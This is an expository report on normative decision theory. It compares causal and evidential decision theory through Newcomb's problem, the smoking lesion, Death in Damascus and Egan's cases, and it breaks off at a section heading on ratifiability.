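# Why no decision theory satisfies every intuitive principle: the main counterexamples, the impossibility proofs and the replies

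## What a decision theory is and what we ask of it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. In this report, a decision theory is a rule that classifies an agent's possible choices as rational or irrational, given what the agent believes and wants. The rule concerns how agents ought to choose, so evidence that people often choose differently does not refute it.

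Philosophers, mathematicians and economists have proposed such rules since at least the 1920s. Critics of each well-known rule have found cases in which it seems to go wrong. There are also proofs that no rule, including any not yet proposed, can satisfy certain combinations of attractive principles.

### Options, states and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the basic ideas with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her options are to take it or leave it at home. The states are rain and no rain, where a state is a way the world might be that the agent's choice does not cause. An option and a state together lead to an outcome, such as being dry but having an umbrella to carry.

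To complete the description, we need her credences and her utilities. Her credences are her degrees of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, and her credence in rain is 0.6. Her utilities are numbers that measure how much she wants each outcome.

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

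The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by credence. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, so she should take the umbrella.

The distances between utilities matter as well as their order, because they describe which gambles she would accept. Suppose that being wet has a utility of 2, being dry and encumbered 4, and being dry and free 8. The order is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it. In the table, carrying the umbrella lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so she would leave it behind only if the chance of dry weather were better than even. In the second version it lies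 a third of the way up, so any chance better than one in three is enough. The actual chance is 0.4, which is too low in the first version but high enough in the second. Utility in this sense measures preference, and it need not be selfish or track money or pleasure.

Why should anyone go by the average? The best-known answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, it concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options with known chances of various prizes, and it rests on four conditions:

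- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, ranking one above the other or counting them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so after one mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

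An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when the prizes can be assigned utilities such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for agents who don't know the chances of the outcomes, deriving their credences as well as their utilities from their preferences. Given these theorems, someone who rejects independence, for example, cannot keep expected utility as a complete account of rational preference.

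### Two ways to weigh the states

The states in a decision problem must be chosen carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing as a state when studying makes it more likely. He could repair the argument by using states that his studying does not affect, such as how hard the exam is.

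Once the states are things the agent does not cause, there are still two ways to weigh them. Write Cr(S) for her credence in state S, and u(A, S) for the utility of the outcome of option A in that state. Causal decision theory (CDT) gives each option the value

CDT(A) = sum over all states S of Cr(S) × u(A, S).

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses her credence in the state on the supposition that she takes the option:

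EDT(A) = sum over all states S of Cr(S | A) × u(A, S).

The conditional credence Cr(S | A) is Cr(S and A) divided by Cr(A). *Tournament Decision Theory*, a paper that proposes a successor to CDT, describes the philosophical difference between CDT and evidential decision theory roughly this way: CDT favors options that are likely to have better effects, while evidential decision theory favors options that are evidence for better outcomes.

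When the choice is no evidence about the state, Cr(S | A) equals Cr(S) for every option A and state S. The two sums then match term by term, and the theories agree. (If the option and state together still leave the outcome to chance, both theories must also use the same chances.) Most everyday decisions are like this. The walker's choice, for example, is normally no evidence about the weather.

CDT and EDT recommend different acts if we change the example. Suppose that low air pressure, which the walker does not notice, both brings rain and makes her more inclined to take the umbrella. According to her diary, she takes it on half of all days. It has rained on nine in ten of the days when she took it and on three in ten of the days when she left it, which makes six in ten overall. She has no reason to think today is different. Under CDT, the probability of rain is still 0.6, so taking the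 umbrella is still worth 5 and leaving it 4. Under EDT, taking it is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should leave it at home, even though leaving it does not prevent rain.

Decisions like this, in which the choice is evidence about a state it does not cause, are called Newcomb-like problems after the most famous example, Newcomb's problem. The philosopher David Lewis objected that EDT recommends "managing the news", or acting to receive good signs about matters one cannot influence.

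EDT's formula divides by the agent's credence that she will take the option, but Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that someone who is still deciding should have no credences about what she will decide. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, thinks a deliberating agent may have such credences, though asking her to bet on her own choice is a poor way to measure them because the bet may influence the choice.

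### The principles

Most of the disputes about decision theories turn on a handful of principles, each of which is hard to reject when one considers it alone:

- Dominance: if one option has a better outcome than another in every state, the agent should prefer it.
- Followers of the right theory should do at least as well as followers of other theories who face the same problem.
- A theory's advice should hold up once the agent takes it, so that an option it permits still looks best when she supposes that she will choose it (such an option is ratifiable).
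- However awkward the decision, the theory should permit at least one option.
- The sure-thing principle: if the agent prefers one option given that some event happens, and also given that it does not, she should prefer that option outright.
- Transitivity, which requires among other things that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- An agent who has made a good plan should keep to it when the time comes, provided that nothing has happened which the plan did not allow for.

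Several of these principles need qualifying. The student misused dominance, which should apply only when the choice doesn't affect the states. Causal theorists add no further restriction, but evidential theorists also require that the choice not be evidence about the states, and much of the dispute between the two camps is over that extra requirement. The sure-thing principle needs a similar restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reasonable only when the states are probabilistically independent of the options, which is the stricter of the two readings.

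Whether a theory satisfies the principle about doing as well as others depends on which problems are considered. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) points out that for almost any pair of theories, one can construct cases in which each does better on average than the other. He describes a problem with several successive choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, although evidential theorists usually cite average returns in their own favour. We therefore can't expect one theory to do best in every problem, and the principle needs an account of which problems are a fair test.

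Transitivity has a more practical defence, the money pump. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she is willing to swap it for B, then B for C, and then to pay a small sum to swap C for A. She ends up with A again, but with less money. Critics such as Larry Temkin reply that different features may matter in different comparisons. Among three cars, speed might decide between the first and second, safety between the second and third, and beauty between the first and third. John Broome answers that the value of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with.

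The usual example for plans is Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens unbound and then sail home. He foresees that their song will change what he wants, so he has himself tied to the mast. Some theorists think a rational agent can resolve to follow the best plan and then do so, at least when her basic preferences have not changed as his do. Others find it hard to see how she could choose against the preferences she has when the time comes. They say that if she values keeping her word to herself, her preferences should already reflect that.

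### Counterexamples and impossibility results

A counterexample to a decision theory is a case in which the theory gives a verdict that people reject. An opponent of EDT might argue that it is false because it implies that the walker with the diary should leave her umbrella at home, which is plainly silly. Mizrahi, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues that such a case shows only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false. One such assumption is that we should trust our intuition about the case.

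One could also give up other assumptions. Levi rejects Newcomb's problem because it relies on credences about one's own choices, which he thinks a deliberating agent cannot have. Another reply is that the description of the outcomes may leave out something the agent cares about, such as regret. But if a defender can add whatever feature would make a choice fit the theory, the theory no longer rules anything out.

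A sound counterexample refutes only the theory it targets. *Egan and Agents* starts from Andy Egan's dilemma, that both CDT and EDT have counterexamples, and defends a slightly revised EDT. *Tournament Decision Theory* tries to improve on CDT with a rule that compares options in pairs. Egan's dilemma gives no reason to think that every such revision must fail.

An impossibility result could give one. It is a proof that no theory satisfies all of a stated set of principles. The list above is enough for a small example. No theory can judge options by their causal expected utility, permit only ratifiable options and always permit at least one. In some decisions, such as the one in the story known as Death in Damascus, whichever option the agent supposes she will take, another then has a higher causal expected utility. No option is ratifiable in such a decision, so the theory would have to permit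 none and also permit at least one, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't depend on a judgment about which option is right.

The published proofs are more complex but have the same structure. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that a theory that removes this kind of instability must also give up the sure-thing principle.

Such a proof shows that we must give up at least one of the principles, but not which one. It also has no force against someone who rejects one of its assumptions. The small proof above assumes causal expected utility, so it doesn't affect EDT, nor does it affect someone who never believed that every decision has a permissible option. One can also reply that the troublesome decision could never arise, but then one has to explain what is incoherent about it.

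### How much an intuition weighs

An intuition about a case is a judgement, not derived from a theory, that some choice is right or wrong. Theorists disagree about whether such judgements are evidence. *How to not do decision theory backwards*, an online essay, argues that merely feeling that one should choose A is no reason to choose it, and that if A is the right choice, other reasons justify it. The essay caricatures the opposite approach with the example of a friend who cannot work out the odds in a complicated game, feels strongly that he should play, and concludes that he must be likely to win. The essay holds that intuitions about the right choice help us discover possible reasons, which we should then judge on their own merits.

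The main objection, which the essay itself raises, is that an intuition may be evidence of a good reason that we cannot yet put into words. This seems right for a nurse or a chess player, whose hunches have been tested thousands of times. It is less convincing where feedback is poor, as it is in decision theory. CDT and EDT agree whenever the choice is no evidence about the state, which is true of most decisions people have practice in making. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, likewise argues that intuitions from familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between the two. The cases that could settle it tend to involve near-perfect predictors, which nobody has experience with.

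Intuitions also vary between cases with the same structure. According to *Tournament Decision Theory*, lay opinion on Newcomb's problem is split, while intuitions about medical cases with the same structure clearly favour CDT. Either the story about boxes and predictors misleads people or the medical story does, and we cannot tell which from the intuitions alone.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors on both sides say a theory gets a case "right" without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. He proposes measuring a theory by how well a whole population would fare if the theory were imposed on it, for instance through education or policy. Under certain assumptions, a theory of his own does best. This measure makes the comparison clearer, but it will not persuade everyone. Causal decision theorists have long held that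 Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and someone who believes that has no reason to accept average success as the test of a rational choice.

General principles draw on intuition too, so relying on them instead of cases doesn't avoid the problem. Many people find independence compelling when they read it. But when they choose one gamble from each of two pairs devised by the economist Maurice Allais, their choices together violate it, and they see nothing wrong with that. Theorists sometimes openly justify a principle by the result it helps them derive. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, wrote of one of his conditions that "the axiom is there because we need it", and said that his prior confidence in the result he wanted to derive justified it.

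## Newcomb's problem: dominance against the best evidence

Newcomb's problem is the best-known decision in which CDT and EDT disagree. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing).

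A predictor has already examined her and forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He has usually been right about the people who faced this choice before her, one-boxers and two-boxers alike. She knows all this but not what he forecast in her case, and nobody can change the contents of the boxes now.

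| | He predicted one-boxing | He predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that she gets $1,000 more by doing so whether or not the million is there, and her choice has no effect on which column of the table she is in. If the million is there, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. A friend who could see into the opaque box would tell her to take both, whatever was in it.

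The argument for taking one box is that the predictor has very probably forecast whatever she chooses. If she takes one box, she will very probably find $1 million in it, and if she takes both, she will very probably leave with $1,000. Almost everyone who took one box became a millionaire and almost no one who took both did, and she has no reason to think she is an exception.

The usual argument for two-boxing applies the dominance principle. Evidential theorists deny that the principle applies here, because the choice is strong evidence about the forecast. Some two-boxers don't rely on dominance either. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells claim that the causal version of the principle has counterexamples, and they defend two-boxing with a different principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

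### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose that it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose also that the agent cares only about the money and values each dollar equally. Then

EDT(one box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

EDT(both boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

The two expected values are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, which gives p = 0.5005. EDT therefore recommends one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The threshold is low because the opaque box can hold a thousand times as much as the other. If it could hold only ten times as much, the threshold would be 0.55.

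CDT evaluates both options using the same value, q, for her credence that he forecast one-boxing. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the values of q and p.

Nozick, who favoured two-boxing, thought that opinions would differ only if the predictor were almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if p were 0.6. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts this, pointing out that several recent authors set the accuracy at 90% and that anyone who accepts the calculation above should one-box at much lower levels too. Some people think that a perfect predictor would make one-boxing rational, since the agent would be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel's argument that two-boxing would still be rational,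 because a one-boxer who is certain to get $1,000,000 would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

According to Nozick, most people find the answer obvious but "divide almost evenly" over what it is, and many think the other half are being silly. Newcomb himself would have taken one box. In the *Survey Results* from PhilPapers' latest survey of professional philosophers, run in late 2020, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and 31% gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

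### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The smoking lesion is a medical case with the same structure as Newcomb's problem. A genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer. In the usual version, smoking itself is harmless. The agent would enjoy smoking and must decide whether to smoke without knowing if she has the lesion.

Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 have the lesion. All of them will get cancer, and nobody else will. Ninety of the people with the lesion smoke, and so do 90 of the 900 without it. For the agent, smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 1,000.

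Half of the 180 smokers have the lesion, compared with 10 of the 820 non-smokers, or about 1.2%. EDT uses these separate rates, which give smoking a value of 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −490 and abstaining a value of about −12, so she should abstain. CDT uses the overall rate of 10% for both options, which makes smoking worth −90 and abstaining −100, so she should smoke. Most people side with CDT here. If she abstains, she gives up something she enjoys and prevents nothing. Sjölander chose the case as a teaching example because it is relatively uncontroversial.

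Defenders of EDT can accept the popular verdict and deny that their theory conflicts with it. We calculated as if the agent were a random member of the population, but she knows more about herself than that. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving. All 100 people with the lesion have the craving, and so do 100 people without it. Nine in ten of those with the craving smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and nobody without the craving smokes. As before, there are 180 smokers, of whom 90 have the lesion.

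Now suppose she notices the craving. This is bad news, because half of the people with the craving have the lesion. But the proportion is the same among those who smoke and those who abstain, so her choice gives her no further evidence about whether she has it. EDT now assigns smoking a value of 10 − 500 = −490 and abstaining a value of −500, so it recommends smoking, as CDT does.

Philosophers call this the tickle defence, where the tickle is the craving. Ellery Eells, who developed it in the early 1980s, argued that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what she believes and wants, she already has whatever evidence her choice would give her. The defence's weak point is its assumption that she has this self-knowledge. If the lesion works in a way she cannot detect, perhaps by making her slightly worse at keeping resolutions,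 then her choice is still evidence of the lesion and EDT still tells her to abstain.

The tickle defence might also lead evidentialists to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and some of them, including Jeffrey, have tried to reconcile EDT with two-boxing. Whether this works depends on how the predictor works. Neal discusses a story by other authors in which an oracle on a game show asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she is, and knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can infer before deciding that the opaque box is empty, so EDT tells her to take both. Neal doesn't count this as a real Newcomb problem, because he requires that, given either choice, nothing the agent knows about herself changes how likely she thinks the predictor is to be right. This condition rules out the tickle defence by stipulation, so EDT recommends one box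 in every problem that meets it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same issue without a predictor. Two isolated players each do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose they know they are psychological twins. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other will too, though it doesn't cause the other to do so. EDT recommends cooperating, while CDT recommends not cooperating.

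### Why aren't the two-boxers rich?

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money. The argument is named after the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which David Lewis, a two-boxer, reported in 1981 as standard among his opponents.

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, warns against arguing that one-boxing is rational because it has the highest expected return. The expected return here is the average return given that one takes the option, which is how EDT already values options, so a causal theorist has no reason to accept that rational people choose the option with the highest expected return. Wells thinks the argument is better as an inference to the best explanation. Suppose Eva always takes one box, Casey always takes both, and over the years Eva becomes far richer. The evidentialist explains the difference by saying that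 Eva is following good advice.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard causalist reply, which Lewis and James Joyce endorsed. They argue that Eva is richer because the predictor had put more money in her boxes before she chose. On a typical occasion, Casey's two boxes held $1,000 in total, and she took all of it. Eva's held $1,001,000, and she left $1,000 behind. Eva could therefore have done better with the boxes she had, but Casey could not have.

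Wells supports the reply with a variant he calls Bluecomb. An observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. Blue-eyed people happen to take one box, and everyone else takes both. The one-boxers become much richer, but nobody would conclude that one-boxing is rational. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar if the predictor works by scanning brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have, with that property in place of blue eyes.

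Bluecomb differs from Newcomb's problem in one respect that matters to an evidentialist. People know the colour of their own eyes, so in Bluecomb the agent learns nothing new from her choice, and EDT recommends both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know whether she has the brain property, and her choice is her best evidence about it. Bluecomb does show that wealth can fail to track rationality, but it doesn't show that this happens in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist will say that Wells has removed what made one-boxing attractive.

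Another response is to question what it means to lack an opportunity. Causalists say that the poor two-boxers never had the chance to become rich. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, compares this claim with Frankfurt cases from the literature on free will. In a Frankfurt case, a man decides on his own to do something, but a bystander would have made him do it if he had been about to decide otherwise. Many philosophers conclude that the man had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that people who accept this conclusion cannot use the causalist's defence of two-boxing. His argument does not apply to causalists who deny that the man lacked the opportunity.

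### Cases in which evidentialists end up poorer

If wealth is the test, causalists can look for problems in which EDT does badly, and an obvious place to start is its attitude to information. Suppose that the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, but can pay to decide without looking. If she looks, an evidentialist will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her choice will no longer give her any evidence about what is in the opaque box. Before looking, however, she treats the fact that she would take both as evidence that the opaque box is empty. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, she expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so Wells calculates that she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. This seems bizarre, but if the fee is an ordinary one, she still ends up richer than the causalist, who looks and takes both boxes.

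In 2008, Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which the evidentialist seems to lose money. The Yankees play the Red Sox in a long series of games and win 90% of them. Before each game, the agent must bet either on the Yankees, risking $2 to win $1, or on the Red Sox, risking $1 to win $2. Before she bets, a perfect predictor of both the game and her choice tells her whether she will win.

If he says she will win, under EDT the Yankees bet is worth $1 and the Red Sox bet $2. If he says she will lose, the values are −$2 and −$1, so she bets on the Red Sox in both cases. But the Red Sox win only one game in ten, so she loses 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 per game on average. Someone who always bets on the Yankees, as Arntzenius says CDT recommends, gains $0.70 per game on average.

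Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied that the argument mixes the points of view before and after the predictor speaks, and that EDT doesn't recommend the bet with the lower average return at either time. Before he speaks, EDT doesn't recommend the Red Sox bet. After he speaks, it does, but by then the Red Sox bet also has the higher average return. Among people who have heard that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox make $2 and those who bet on the Yankees make $1. Among people who have heard that they will lose, the Red Sox bettors lose less.

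Wells accepts this reply and adds a problem for the causalist. Suppose she hears that she will lose and is confident that she will bet on the Yankees. Then she must be confident that the Red Sox will win, so CDT recommends betting on them. The claim that CDT always favours the Yankees assumes that she has no beliefs about what she will do.

He then constructs a case designed to avoid both difficulties. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent will either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which seems a pointless thing to do. A predictor has forecast which she will do and set a light:

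- If the box holds the cheque and he forecast that she would take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and he forecast that she would pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, he tossed another coin to set the light.

She may look at the light at no cost, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. With a perfect predictor, EDT gives the following values, before subtracting any fee for not looking:

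| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| She has seen the light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| She has seen the light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| She has not looked | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

The top row is for the case where the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor forecast that she would, and in that case the light could be on only if the box holds the cheque, so she is certain to gain $6,000 − $3,000. If she takes the box for free, he forecast that instead, and the chance of a cheque is only two in three. The second row is calculated the same way.

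An evidentialist who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees, but if she doesn't look, she will take it for free. The preference reverses because people who pay see the light off three times out of four, while people who take the box for free see it on three times out of four. The light is not probabilistically independent of the choice, so the reversal doesn't violate the restricted form of the sure-thing principle.

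She can foresee that looking would lose her $2,000 on average, while paying $2,000 not to look would lose her $1,000 on average ($1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000), so she pays. The causalist looks, takes the box for free in either case, and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin toss determines whether the box contains the cheque, so neither has a better chance of getting it. Wells concludes that here the difference in wealth does reflect a difference in rationality.

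One objection is that an evidentialist who could bind herself in advance would look at the light, take the box for free and do as well as the causalist. Wells answers that neither agent can bind herself in his example. Since both lack this ability, its absence cannot explain why the evidentialist does worse.

Ahmed also replied directly to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists with the same opportunities. He says the example could give rise to four different decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each.

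The table shows one reason to compare the decisions separately. Among people who have seen the light on, those who pay for the box do better on average, and the same is true among people who have seen it off. This is also the reply to the baseball case. Looking leads the evidentialist to a loss and the causalist to a gain, but their prospects differ only because the two theories recommend different choices afterwards. So it's hard to see it as bad luck if an evidentialist has to pay to protect herself from her own later reasoning.

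### Modelling the predictor

The argument about wealth depends on why the predictor's forecasts match people's choices, which most versions of the story don't explain. Several authors have tried to make progress by specifying exactly how the forecast and the choice are related.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are describing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor fixes how likely each forecast is given each choice, and the agent fixes only how likely she is to make each choice. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor fixes how likely each forecast is, and the agent chooses independently of it. The games are incompatible. If forecasts match choices more often than chance, the choice can be independent of the forecast only when the agent is certain to choose one particular option. On their view, the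 paradox disappears once we specify which game the agent is playing. Neal objects that the second game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is what makes the problem interesting. A causalist can agree that the forecast and the choice are correlated, since two-boxing requires only that the choice does not cause the forecast.

Sjölander uses a causal model in which the forecast may depend on which decision theory the agent follows and on background facts such as her age and education. He compares how well off a population would be under each theory. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when people follow CDT instead of EDT. Under CDT everyone collects the extra $1,000, but the average person loses Δ × $1,000,000 because the opaque box is more often empty. CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001.

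If the predictor looks only at age and education, teaching people CDT doesn't change his forecasts, and each person gains $1,000. If he reads body language or neural activity that depends on the theory they follow, Δ could be close to 1, and each person loses nearly $1 million. The model assumes that people have correct beliefs about the population they belong to, that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, and that theories that give the same advice lead to the same forecasts.

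This result helps someone deciding what to teach before the predictor arrives more than it helps an agent whose boxes are already full or empty. Causal theorists can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes.

Neal's paper is about that later moment. Ahmed once called the problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face, and Neal replies by describing predictors that someone with enough money could employ. Such a predictor sorts people into categories, for example people with a college education and high blood pressure, and bases each prediction on how others in the same category have chosen. His accuracy would be modest but could exceed 0.5005. Neal thinks that picturing the case in this detail makes it clear that the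 agent should take both boxes. This appeals to an intuition that a committed evidentialist may not share, because the agent's choice is still evidence about how people like her tend to choose, and therefore about what is in the opaque box.

Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. If functionalism about consciousness is right, and anything that works like a mind is one, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell that it was a simulation. The agent must then allow that she may be the simulation, and that her choice may cause the predictor to fill the box. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and she cares how much money the real person gets. One-boxing adds $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and costs $1,000 if she isn't, so under CDT the expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5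 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

On this account, CDT recommends two boxes with a realistic predictor and one box with a nearly perfect one. The one-box verdict requires not only the functionalist view but also an agent who cares about more than its own experiences, because otherwise a simulation would have no reason to enrich somebody else. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rule that selects the output of the agent's decision procedure that would have the best results wherever that procedure is run or predicted. It recommends one box without supposing that the agent might be a simulation.

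## Death in Damascus and the psychopath button

In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent believes about the forecast, because doing so pays $1,000 more in either case. In other problems with predictors, neither option is dominant, so CDT's recommendation depends on what she believes about the forecast, and therefore on what she expects herself to do. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper (1978) introduced in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*.

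The agent lives in Aleppo and learns that Death has an appointment with her tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether she will stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus, and he will wait for her in the city he predicted. If she is in the other city, she survives.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |

Suppose Death's forecasts are right 95% of the time, whichever city people choose. She starts out 60% confident that she will go to Damascus, so her credence that Death is there is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. Staying is worth 590 and going is worth 410, so CDT recommends staying.

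She accepts this advice, and her confidence that she will go falls to 30%. But Death has probably foreseen that too. Her credence that he is in Damascus falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, which makes staying worth 320 and going worth 680. CDT now recommends going. As she becomes more confident that she will go, Damascus again becomes the more dangerous city.

Making up her mind doesn't help. If she is certain she will go, going is worth 50 and staying is worth 950. If she is certain she will stay, the values are reversed. Neither city is ratifiable, because each looks worse than the other once she supposes she will choose it.

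Under EDT, each option is worth 50, so it doesn't matter which she picks. That seems right. CDT's advice depends on how likely she initially thought each choice was, and it is hard to see why that should matter. If she knows she is lazy, she will expect to stay at home, so CDT will favor going to Damascus, but her laziness is hardly a reason to go. As James Joyce argued in 2002, she can produce conclusive evidence about what she will do by deciding.

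### Egan's cases

A causal theorist might not be troubled by this, because the two cities are equally dangerous and neither choice looks like a blunder. In 2007, Andy Egan published cases in which one option does look like a blunder.

In the best known of Egan's cases, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks it would be irrational for Paul to press it.

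To see why CDT can disagree, suppose Paul assigns a utility of 10 to surviving in a world without psychopaths, 0 to the status quo and −100 to his own death. He thinks there is a 90% chance that he is a psychopath if he presses and a 0.5% chance if he doesn't. At first he is only 5% confident that he will press, so his credence that he is a psychopath is also about 5%. Using this figure, CDT values pressing at about 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Refraining is worth 0, so according to CDT he should press.

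If he decides to press, though, he will think it 90% likely that he is a psychopath, and pressing will then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. EDT uses that value from the start and recommends refraining. But refraining isn't ratifiable either. If he decides to refrain, he will be nearly sure that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing will look even better than it did at the start, at about 9.5.

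*Egan and Agents* reports strong support for Egan's verdict in informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory. The paper also turns Lewis's complaint about managing the news against causalists, arguing that in this case the causalist ignores bad news about what his own act will cause.

Egan's murder lesion has the same structure. The agent is deciding whether to shoot King Alfred. If she kills him, his brother will bring about a golden age. If she misses, Alfred will have her tortured. Some people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to kill but makes their hands shake, so they always miss. In the version Joyce (2009) uses in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, 30% of people have the lesion. Of these, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of people without it.

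| | She has the lesion (credence 0.3) | She doesn't (credence 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | torture: −10 | golden age: 10 |
| Refrain | status quo: 0 | status quo: 0 |

At the start, shooting has a causal expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But three in four of the people who shoot have the lesion (21% of the population out of 28%), so shooting is worth −5 given that she shoots. Only one in eight of those who refrain have it, so shooting would be worth 7.5 given that she refrains. Again neither option is ratifiable, and most people think she shouldn't shoot.

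### A preference for dying at home

*Tournament Decision Theory* gives Death in Damascus a similar asymmetry. The agent's friends and family live in Aleppo, and if she has to die, she would much rather die among them than alone after a hard ride through the desert. To keep the arithmetic simple, let Death be a perfect predictor.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
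| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

EDT assigns 100 to staying and 0 to going, so it recommends staying. This also seems the sensible choice, since she will almost certainly die either way.

For CDT, let p be her credence that she will stay, which is also her credence that Death is in Aleppo. Then

CDT(stay) = 100p + 1,100(1 − p) = 1,100 − 1,000p

CDT(go) = 1,000p + 0 × (1 − p) = 1,000p.

Both options are worth 550 when p = 0.55. CDT recommends staying if she is less than 55% confident that she will stay, and going if she is more confident than that. So it recommends staying, the sensible choice, only to someone who thinks she is fairly likely to go. If she is sure that she will stay at home with her family, CDT recommends leaving for Damascus, where Death will be waiting.

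### Requiring ratifiable options

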